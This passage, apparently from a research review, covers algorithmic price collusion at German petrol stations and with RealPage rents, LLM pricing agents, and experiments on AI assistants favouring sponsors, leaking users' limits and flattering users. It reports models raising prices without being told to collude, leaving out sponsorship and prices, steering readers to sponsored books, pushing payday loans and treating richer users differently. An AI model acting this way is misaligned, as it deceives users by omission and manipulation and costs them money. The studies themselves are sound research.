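The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to the authorities in real time so that drivers can find cheap petrol. This also lets a station's software detect a competitor's price cut almost at once. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to study what happened to *margins*, the gap between what stations charge and what they pay for fuel.

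No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain in a summary of the accepted paper that the team checked how often a station changed its prices, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to the oil price and to the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviours shifted abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017, as the software reached the market.

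Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, such as by having better managers, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office that subsidises the software will persuade many of its stations to use it, regardless of local conditions.

They then compared markets of different sizes, as in the table. In the 2021 draft, a monopoly is a station with no competitor in its postcode.

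| | 2021 draft | Accepted version |
|---|---|---|
| Stations that adopted | about 30% | about 20% |
| Average effect of adoption on margins | +9% | +15% |
| Monopoly station adopts | no significant change | no increase |
| Some but not all competitors adopt | no change (two stations) | no increase (two or three stations) |
| All competitors adopt | +38% (two stations) | almost +40% (two or three stations) |

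The estimate for markets where every station adopted is less certain than it appears in the table. MSI (2024), which hosted a talk by Ershov after the paper came out, gives 30%. The draft reported an increase of 3.2 cents a litre.

If the software only helped stations forecast demand, monopolists should have gained too, but in the draft their average margins didn't rise and their highest prices fell. The result for markets where only one station adopted is harder to reconcile with Brown and MacKay's theory, in which one fast seller is enough to raise both sellers' prices.

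The timing also suggests that the software learned to collude. In their 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing software. Around the same time, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. A station that expects competitors to match its cuts immediately has little to gain from cutting its price.

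However, this evidence is indirect. The researchers had to guess which stations had adopted the software, and a station alone in its postcode may have a competitor just across the boundary. They also couldn't see which software each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that a2i Systems' program was widely adopted in Germany. Two stations that buy the same program might charge higher prices because of how the supplier designed it, even if neither program had learned anything about the other.

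### Landlords who share software

In the American rental market, researchers know which companies used the same software. RealPage sells programs that recommend rents to landlords, and for years these drew on confidential data from competing landlords. In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that landlords used a RealPage algorithm to set rents for nearly a quarter of homes in American apartment buildings.

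Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected data on rents, vacancies and software use from 2005 to 2019. They found that the software made rents follow the market more closely, with landlords who used it charging less in downturns and more in recoveries. The software was therefore partly doing ordinary forecasting, which can help tenants when demand is weak.

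To look for coordination, the researchers estimated how tenants choose between buildings and tested whether competition or coordination better explained the rents. A competing landlord counts a tenant who moves to the building across the road as a loss, but a landlord who sets rents to maximise the two buildings' combined profit does not. In the pricing rule for rival firms described earlier, maximising combined profit removes the part of the price elasticity that comes from customers who would switch, and with it the pressure that keeps prices down.

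Among landlords who used the same software, the data fitted joint profit maximisation better than competition. In slides prepared for the Federal Trade Commission, Calder-Wang and Kim report no such pattern between users of different programs. Landlords who were merely reacting to the same local boom would have had no reason to split by software. The researchers stress that their test is not forensic evidence of price fixing.

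Estimates of the cost to tenants vary widely. The paper puts the extra markup at $25 a month for each of 4.2 million homes, or about $1.3 billion a year, while the slides from the same month give $53. White House economists estimated $70 a month and $3.8 billion for 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The effect may be limited because apartment buildings are usually almost full. Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol, whose argument appears in PYMNTS, point out that a nearly full building can't take many tenants from a competitor that raises its rents, so the competitor already had little fear of losing tenants to it.

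Landlords might also charge more without colluding, because they learn more about demand from shared data. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are trying to separate this effect from collusion in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. The distinction matters for the law because a court that bans data sharing will stop the first effect, but won't necessarily stop a program that uses public prices to raise its customers' joint profit.

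### How the RealPage case ended

The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents and, according to ProPublica, to stop surveying landlords for it. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* adds that some of the data used to train RealPage's models must be at least a year old and that a court monitor will check compliance.

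Tenants had brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment companies. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, says the court did not decide who was right. The cases therefore did not establish whether the software was illegal.

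The law firm Taft concludes in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that landlords can continue mostly as before. RealPage can still advise competing landlords, and the pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulation learned to collude using only prices that everyone could see.

McQuade (2025) argues that existing antitrust law doesn't deal adequately with such schemes and that new laws should target the features that make them harmful. San Francisco banned some rent-setting software in 2024. In October 2025, New York State passed a law on shared pricing algorithms that covers rents, and California passed one that covers all industries.

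Laws against shared software won't cover programs that learn separately to keep prices high. Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries a company breaks no competition law by adopting pricing software on its own. They suggest that regulators test programs in simulated markets and flag those that immediately retaliate against every price cut. Calvano and colleagues propose something similar. An investigator can rerun a program under different conditions, which isn't possible with a sales manager's decisions.

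### Language models as pricing agents

A company can tell a language model in plain English to set prices, so the model doesn't need 850,000 periods of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had models such as GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. They asked the models to maximise long-run profit and showed them past prices and sales, but never told them to collude. Prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred periods.

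Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The models' reasoning about the risk of starting a price war also helped keep prices up. A company could therefore encourage collusion by accident, with an instruction that looks legally harmless.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and gets weaker results. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the models set sales quantities for several products instead of prices. They tend to divide the products between them, so each firm faces less competition.

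*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) challenges the idea that such collusion would survive in real markets. Two copies of the same model keep prices high when both give weight to future profit, but collusion weakens when the agents differ, for example in model size or in how much weight they give to future profit. The same pattern appeared with GPT-5-mini. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the cost of supply and below the normal competitive price.

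Regulators could easily require this instruction, but companies have little reason to adopt it voluntarily, because an agent that prices below the normal competitive level gives up profit its owner could have earned without colluding. The results with different agents are more reassuring, as long as competing companies choose different models. If most of them build on the same model, their agents will be more like the matching pairs that colluded.

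### Counting firms

These studies are consistent with the idea that more firms usually means more competition. In Calvano and colleagues' simulation, going from two firms to four cut the extra profit from 85% to 56% of the maximum. But pricing software can raise margins without changing market concentration. When the two equally large petrol stations in a German town both adopt it, their margins rise by about a third while the HHI stays at 5,000.

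One simple way to correct the HHI for shared software is to count all users of the same program as a single firm. Suppose five landlords each have 20% of a local market, which gives an HHI of 2,000. If three of them use the same program, the corrected HHI is 60² + 20² + 20² = 4,400. This correction fits Calder-Wang and Kim's finding that landlords coordinate within one program but not across programs. The corrected figure is an upper limit, since landlords can reject a recommended rent and those with full buildings have less to gain from coordination.

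The correction doesn't work for stations whose separate programs have learned to match each other's price cuts, or for retailers whose software responds faster. In those markets, a regulator would also need to know how quickly each firm can change its prices and whether it can see its rivals' prices. Mergers may need a stricter test too, because Brown and MacKay find that a merger can raise prices more when firms use pricing algorithms.

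The petrol and rent studies don't examine personalised prices, where buyers could lose more. If both shops on the street knew the most each customer would pay and used the same software to maximise their joint profit, buyers would gain nothing from their purchases, just as if one company owned both shops, even though the shops would still officially count as two competitors.

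## Experiments on AI assistants with a conflict of interest

An AI assistant can cost buyers as much by steering them towards a more expensive product as pricing software does by raising prices. Outsiders can rarely see what a company has optimised its assistant for, so researchers have recreated the conflict of interest, usually by adding a few sentences to a model's instructions. Their experiments show what a deployer could get an assistant to do, but not how many deployers do it.

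### Asking an assistant to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions to the model, which users don't see, named a few sponsoring airlines and encouraged but didn't require the model to favour them. A user then asked for help choosing between two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

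Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The models differed widely, and their ranking depended on which behaviour the researchers measured.

| Model | Recommends the dearer sponsored flight | Doesn't say that the flight is sponsored | Suggests a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 60% or more |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 61–76% | 60% or more |
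| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 60% or more |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

The figures on disclosure come from a test in which the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor and wanted to book. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and GPT-5.1 did so about 88% of the time. Sponsorship was assigned at random, so an honest assistant would have described the sponsored flight more favourably in at most half of these conversations. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in about 96% of them.

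The models misled users by leaving out information. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. On average, the models omitted the price in 21% of the conversations in which they mentioned the sponsored flight, and omitted the sponsorship in 65%. Older and weaker models omitted the price most often (GPT-3.5 did so 92% of the time), although Qwen-3 Next still did so 24% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 always gave the price but almost never mentioned the sponsorship.

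In a separate test, a user with serious money problems asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote the payday lenders when doing so was "necessary for the user's benefit". Payday loans are short-term and very expensive, so a model that followed this condition would rarely have suggested one. Nine of the ten models tested suggested one at least 60% of the time.

When Wu and colleagues stated the site's commission and the user's wealth, most models responded to the user's wealth but less consistently to the commission, so they were not simply maximising the site's revenue. A deployer that trained a model on sales figures might therefore get one that sells much more effectively than the models did under these instructions. The researchers tested only instructions, and only flights that differed mainly in price.

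Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest didn't reliably fix the problem either. Most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but many still didn't put the customer first completely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, often more than 90% of the time.

### What a user can do about it

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They then tried four short requests that a user could add to the question.

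| What the user adds | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

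The table may matter less than the paper's title suggests, because the most successful request also includes an instruction to pick the cheapest flight. Travellers who care about more than price could instead ask the model to disregard sponsors, which worked nearly as well. Both requests worked better than the site's own instructions. When Maier and colleagues used those instructions to tell GPT-4o to consider only the customer, its rate fell from 45% to 26%.

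These requests protect only people who know to make them. Like the aware buyers in the hidden-charge model, those people could get good advice while everyone else kept paying for the sponsored flight. Maier and colleagues expect price-comparison services to limit how much more a sponsored product can cost, as those services did for air fares. But a comparison table can show only the flights on the list it draws from, and a deployer could leave the cheapest ones off that list.

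The payday loans were the exception. The ten open models promoted a lender or a payday loan in 958 of 1,000 conversations, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts included any mention, even a warning, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated them by less than 2%. Maier and colleagues argue that people in financial distress cannot compare offers, so only safety training can protect them. But they tried their four requests only on flights, so asking a model to disregard sponsors might help with loans too.

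The replication also shows that the exact percentages depend heavily on how the replies are judged. In both studies, another language model read the replies and decided whether they recommended the sponsored flight. On the same 1,000 replies, three different judges put the rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. An early version of the replication gave 4.7% because the judge used up its word limit on reasoning and never returned a verdict. Asking for a table had a large effect with all three judges.

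### Steering real readers

Those experiments involved no real travellers, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied real readers. The researchers recruited 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States and let each choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. They secretly chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some readers used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models.

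| How readers chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books shown first and described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

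Readers who chose at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Readers using the search page picked one only slightly more often, and replacing the page with a chat made no significant difference. Most of the effect came from the instruction to persuade.

The five models were about equally persuasive, even though Wu and colleagues had found large differences between models. This may be because models differ in how readily they act on a deployer's hint, but not much in how well they can carry out a direct order. If so, choosing a well-behaved model protects users only when the deployer hints instead of giving direct orders.

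The models promoted sponsored books partly by making the alternatives look worse. They rarely made things up, but they added caveats and warnings to unsponsored books more often than to sponsored ones, by 55 percentage points, and wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model hedged about the other books or described them flatly. The models chose these tactics as they talked, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

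In the main persuasion group, only 22% of readers reported any bias. Those who did identified the books the model had promoted with 80% accuracy. The low rate of suspicion matters for competition because customers who don't suspect bias have no reason to switch.

### Whether the readers lost anything

After choosing a book, each reader could keep it or take $1 instead. If the persuasive models had talked people into books they didn't really want, more readers in the three groups that talked to those models should have taken the dollar. Salvi and colleagues found no significant difference between groups, with 30% to 39% of readers keeping the book in each.

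This result is evidence against the simple view that persuasion leaves people with things they don't value. But the test can detect a loss only if the chosen book is worth less than a dollar to the reader. Suppose a reader would have chosen a book worth $4 to them, and the assistant talks them into one worth $2. The reader would keep either book, so the test misses the $2 loss. Readers also had to value the book before reading it, when the sales pitch was still fresh.

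The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points among readers whose chat had listed sponsored books first without persuasion, and by 1.2 points among those who used the search page, which was not statistically significant. Some readers who changed their minds may have realised they had been misled about the book, while others may just have resented the manipulation.

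The stakes were also low. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of recent decades, so even a random title was probably a decent read. Participants paid nothing for their choice, so in the earlier formula for a user's gain, *v* − *p* − *t*, the price *p* was zero, and steering could only slightly reduce the value *v*. The flight experiment had no human participants, but the sponsored ticket cost about $750 more for much the same trip, so a real traveller who took the advice would be clearly worse off.

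### Dearer options for wealthier users

An assistant can also steer its user when nobody has asked it to. In the flight experiment, the models recommended the sponsored ticket 64% of the time to users who seemed well-off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat rich and poor users differently even without a sponsor.

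They ran 325,000 trials with 13 models acting as personal agents. Each agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or PhD programmes. The 32 invented users differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, and the agent could look up these details or read the user's emails. Rich and poor users made the same requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", which gave no clue to their income. In some trials they also asked for the cheapest option, asked for quality or set a maximum price. The researchers then calculated a gap for each model:

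gap = average price recommended to wealthy users − average price recommended to users in financial trouble

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with usable data. The table shows the gap for three of them, and the gap when users asked for the cheapest flight.

| Model | Flights overall | Health insurance, per month | Flights when the user asks for the cheapest |
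|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |

A gap alone doesn't show that anyone is worse off. A wealthy traveller may well prefer a direct flight in business class, as a good human assistant would guess, and someone with money troubles may be glad that the agent left out the expensive seats. Priyanshu and colleagues say that the gap has no clear meaning for welfare. They also compared both groups with users the agent knew nothing about. Personal information raised the average price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor ones. The agents therefore upsold wealthy users by more than they saved poor ones, but even that could reflect what wealthy people want.

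This excuse doesn't apply when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users who asked for the cheapest, and flights averaging $128 to poor users who made the same request. The list of available flights was the same for both groups, so the agent could have recommended the cheaper ones to wealthy users too. It rarely mentioned that it had considered anything besides price.

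Claude Opus 4.8 did better on the same test. It had the largest gap overall, but the gap nearly disappeared when users asked for the cheapest flight. Much of its steering therefore looks like a guess about what users would like. Only a test that includes an explicit instruction can distinguish an agent that guesses at users' preferences from one that steers them regardless of what they ask for.

Hiding information from the agent helped only for some kinds of information. Blocking access to users' finances shrank flight gaps from between $92 and $198 to between −$1 and $17. But blocking employment details raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model then relied more on the financial details it could still see. Emails also revealed users' wealth. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of $175 on flights after opening just two emails, because it nearly always opened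 the two about money first.

No deployer had asked for this behavior, but some would profit from it. A booking site that earns a 10% commission would make about $21 more from a wealthy customer than from a poor one if each bought at Gemini's average price for their group, so the site would have little reason to correct the model. But all of the users in the experiment were invented, and each made a single request.

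Models also have default preferences when they know nothing about the user. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same 3,600 choices between New York hotel rooms. The rooms GPT-5.4 booked cost $247 a night on average, compared with $393 for Phi-4 Mini. Five of the models nearly always chose the first hotel listed, so a website could steer their bookings by changing the order. An expensive recommendation is therefore evidence of a sponsor's influence only if the same model would have chosen something cheaper without the sponsor.

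### Agents that give away their user's limit

A numerical price cap closed the wealth gap for most of the capable models, although not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the agent then holds a figure that any seller would like to know. In Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment, a secret budget leaked less than a description of the user did. Removing all financial language from the descriptions helped only a little, and estimates of the user's limit still rose by 85 cents for each extra dollar of the actual limit. Alavi and Nozari suggest routing requests through an intermediary that hides who is asking, or rotating the profiles that agents present to sellers, though both would make the agent's help less personal.

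*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) uses simulated negotiations to estimate how much users could lose if the agent bargaining for them leaks their limit, meaning the worst terms they would accept. A careful agent that followed fixed rules and never revealed the limit scored 0.70 on average, on a scale where a deal at the limit scores 0. When the researchers added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, every deal landed exactly on it and the score fell to 0. A real seller might not believe a stated limit, since buyers often understate what they can pay, but it has less reason to doubt one it inferred from how the agent shops.

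Language models reveal a lot of private information without much prompting. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulates bargaining in supply chains, where each buyer's agent has one of two private types. The agents truthfully revealed their type in about half of their messages and posed as the other type in fewer than 5%. They revealed it almost equally often whichever type they had (52% and 48%), which looks more like a habit than a tactic, although buyers can sometimes gain by proving that they won't pay much.

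Staying within a budget is also a weak test of how well an agent negotiates. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) has a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggle, and rules out any price above the buyer's budget or below the seller's wholesale cost. If the budget is $200 and the wholesale cost is $40, a buyer's agent that pays $199 has obeyed its instructions but left nearly all the gains to the seller. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) directly tests whether an agent reveals its user's private limit. In one scenario, an agent sells a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and the buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the owner would take. The agent has to keep the negotiation going without revealing that figure.

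### Loyal agents that others can steer

An agent that works only for its user can still make choices that benefit advertisers instead. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested a version of GPT-5.6 in a simulated shop that always stocked the best product for the request. The agent bought that product every time until the shop put sponsored products near the top of its search results, which reduced the rate to 63.3%. In another test, the agent never bought one inferior product in 60 attempts, but bought it in 48 of 60 after the shop moved it into a sponsored slot. The shop had labelled these slots as sponsored.

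A platform can steer users by choosing which questions its assistant asks. Suppose a sponsor's headphones are more comfortable, a rival's have better sound, and both have the same battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort matters more than battery life. The user truthfully says that it does and gets the sponsor's pair, even if sound matters most to them.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this trick on 40 simulated cases. One copy of a language model asked the question, and another copy recommended a product without knowing who the sponsor was. An instruction that only mentioned the platform's commercial interest changed nothing. An instruction to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's raised the share of sponsored recommendations from 40% to 70%. It made 12 of the 40 simulated users worse off and none better off. A judge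 model examined 20 of these conversations and found every recommendation consistent with what the user had said, so an auditor who checked only for consistency would have missed the steering. The test was small, its users were invented, and every product category followed the same simple template.

The agent's understanding of its job may matter too. Wadi and Ma (2026), cited by Li, varied which party the agent worked for and reported that this role could itself make a model favour sponsors. The mild instructions also differed between experiments. The one that swayed most of the models in the flight experiment told the assistant whom to favour, while the one that had no effect in Li's test only said who would benefit and asked the model to stay helpful.

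### Where a sponsorship label can get lost

Advertising rules generally rely on people seeing a label next to each ad and taking it into account. An assistant adds several points where this can fail, starting with the website or service that supplies the ad. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for real ads in the online tools that AI agents use to search or compare products. They found evidence of ads on 579 of about 101,000 public servers, so the practice is still rare. But only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they collected carried an explicit label, and 65% of the links hid their destination.

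Even if an ad is labeled, the model still has to pass the label on, because its answer is often all that the user sees. The models in the flight experiment left out the sponsorship about two-thirds of the time. The danger is smaller when ads stay outside the answer. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit which found that ChatGPT shows its ads below the response. They propose that every ad carry a standard tag that the user's app can display regardless of what the model writes.

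Even when users see a label, it may have little effect on their choices. Among Salvi and colleagues' readers, the share of sponsored choices was 61.2% without labels and 55.5% with labels and an advance warning, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the other one. Labels roughly doubled readers' accuracy at spotting promoted books, so many readers noticed the labels. They may have taken "Sponsored" as a fact about the book rather than a reason to doubt the assistant's arguments for it.

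### More sellers, but only one assistant

None of these experiments varies how many companies compete to be the user's assistant. Each tests one assistant, under given instructions, with a user who can't switch to another. Two simulations come closest, by varying how many shopping platforms make offers to a user's agent.

*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* builds its market from real Amazon reviews and tracks whether the agent finds a product that the user is known to have liked. When the agent asked several platforms instead of one, that product was among the candidates almost nine times out of ten, up from about one in five. But as more platforms joined, the product became less likely to make the agent's shortlist or to be bought, because more offers competed for the same few places. A third of the platforms exaggerated, and they took 73–78% of the top places. Their share fell to 36–41%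 when the agent kept records of which past claims had proved true.

Building such records takes longer when there are more platforms. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, an agent can check a platform's claims only by buying from it, so the number of purchases it needs grows in proportion to the number of platforms. Suppose a user's regular platform offers products worth 0.5 to them, one of 19 others offers products worth 1, and the rest offer nothing of value. If all 20 claim to be perfect, an agent with no records gets an average value of at most 0.15 per purchase over its first ten purchases, so the user would have done better to stay with the regular platform. In a simulation based on Amazon data, the records helped correct exaggerated claims, but users still did worse on average than with their original platform.

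In both simulations, the agent is loyal to the user, and rivals try to get past it. Competition between assistants would instead depend on users noticing bad advice and leaving. The eBook experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would. Few readers noticed the steering, and those who chatted with a persuasive model rated the experience higher than those who used the search page.

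## Experiments on whether competing for users rewards flattery and deception

When an assistant favours its sponsors, a rival without sponsors can offer better advice. Flattery is harder for competition to correct because users may like it. If people prefer an assistant that agrees with them, companies competing for users have a reason to supply one, and a franker company may lose customers. This harms users only if they prefer flattery to honesty, companies train their models on that preference, and the flattery leaves users worse off. Researchers have tested each of these conditions, but mostly one at a time.

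### Advice about people's own lives

The best evidence that people like flattery comes from conversations about personal problems. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version had instructions to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to the 2025 draft by Cheng and colleagues. People who talked to the approving version rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

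Ordinary models often give this kind of approval. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case they chose, the community had decided that the poster had behaved badly. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

Participants were poor at recognising flattery. In the draft, they described the approving version as objective about as often as the disapproving one. In another experiment, people read replies to imagined conflicts. Those who believed an AI had written the replies trusted them less than those who believed a person had, but the flattery changed their judgement just as much. Distrusting an assistant therefore doesn't necessarily protect users from flattery.

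Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) created a neutral version by using a second AI step to remove affirming language. In their experiment, 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging versions, then chose which to keep talking to. The flattering version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

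Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, on topics where they expected flattery to do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. By the end, users of the flattering version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with other people.

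### Thirty decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested a much wider range of choices and found that a flattering chatbot could still help. They gave about 1,500 American adults ten tasks each, from a set of 30 that economists use to study decisions. Some tasks had right answers, such as working out a tax bill, while others depended on people's own values, such as deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger.

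Participants first said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then decided without help. In others they talked with a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The chatbot was either a baseline designed to resemble ChatGPT or a more sycophantic version with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

The researchers measured the final gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions. They expressed it in standard deviations, a unit based on how much choices in each task normally vary.

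| | No chat | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the final choices of people who leaned opposite ways | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Although the baseline chatbot favoured users' leanings, it moved their choices away from those leanings and narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect on the gap. The extra flattery therefore mainly cancelled out the effect of the baseline chatbot's other advice.

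Conlon and Schwardmann think the baseline chatbot told people things they had overlooked. Although 62% of its arguments supported the user's side, more than a third supported the other. In tasks with a right answer, it also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, which would be unlikely if it had only confused people. The more sycophantic version improved accuracy by less but made people more certain of their answers. In tasks without a right answer, moving away from a first leaning isn't necessarily an improvement, although people felt surer of their decisions after talking to the baseline chatbot.

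Most experts expected the opposite result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the baseline chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% expected it to push people further towards their initial leanings. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would narrow the gap and that flattery would work against this effect.

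Users didn't reward the extra flattery either. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered more. GPT-5.2 scored 0.18 points higher for usefulness than the older GPT-4o, and people were about 5 percentage points more likely to ask for it again. In this experiment, a company would have attracted more users by offering a better model than by adding flattery.

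### Why the studies seem to disagree

Part of the explanation is that the studies compared different amounts of flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested a wider range in a single experiment. Its 200 participants each discussed policy questions, such as whether to adopt a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. One was the ordinary model, two had instructions to flatter, and an "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement.

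People were less satisfied with the objective version than with the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). But neither flattering version scored significantly better than the ordinary one, which already gave in to users quite often. In a separate test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The ordinary version ended up with the right answer 60% of the time, the objective version 82%, and the most flattering version 9%.

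| Study | Versions compared | Topic | What people liked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving, disapproving | A real conflict | Approving |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering, neutral, challenging | Personal dilemmas | Flattering |
| Naveed and Fain | Flattering, ordinary, objective | Public policy | Flattering and ordinary, about equally |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More flattering, ordinary | 30 varied decisions | Ordinary, by a small margin |

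These results suggest that a company could lose users by flattering them less than current models do, but would gain little by flattering them more. Competition might therefore keep flattery near its present level. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or its tone, so a franker assistant might still succeed if it disagreed more gently.

Heavy flattery may also stop working because people notice it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) found in a mathematical model that users who know a chatbot may be sycophantic quickly detect extreme flattery and become sceptical. In the experiment *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), people who used a sycophantic model trusted it only 58% of the time, and using it lowered their trust. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang,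 2025), an experiment with 224 people, found that a chatbot gained trust by agreeing with users when it didn't also compliment them. The most profitable flattery may therefore be the kind users don't notice.

The topic matters too. Someone describing a quarrel may want to feel understood, and the advice is hard to check. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could earn money by deciding well, so they had a reason to value information. They were more eager to use the chatbot for tasks with a right answer than for moral ones. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity or self-esteem.

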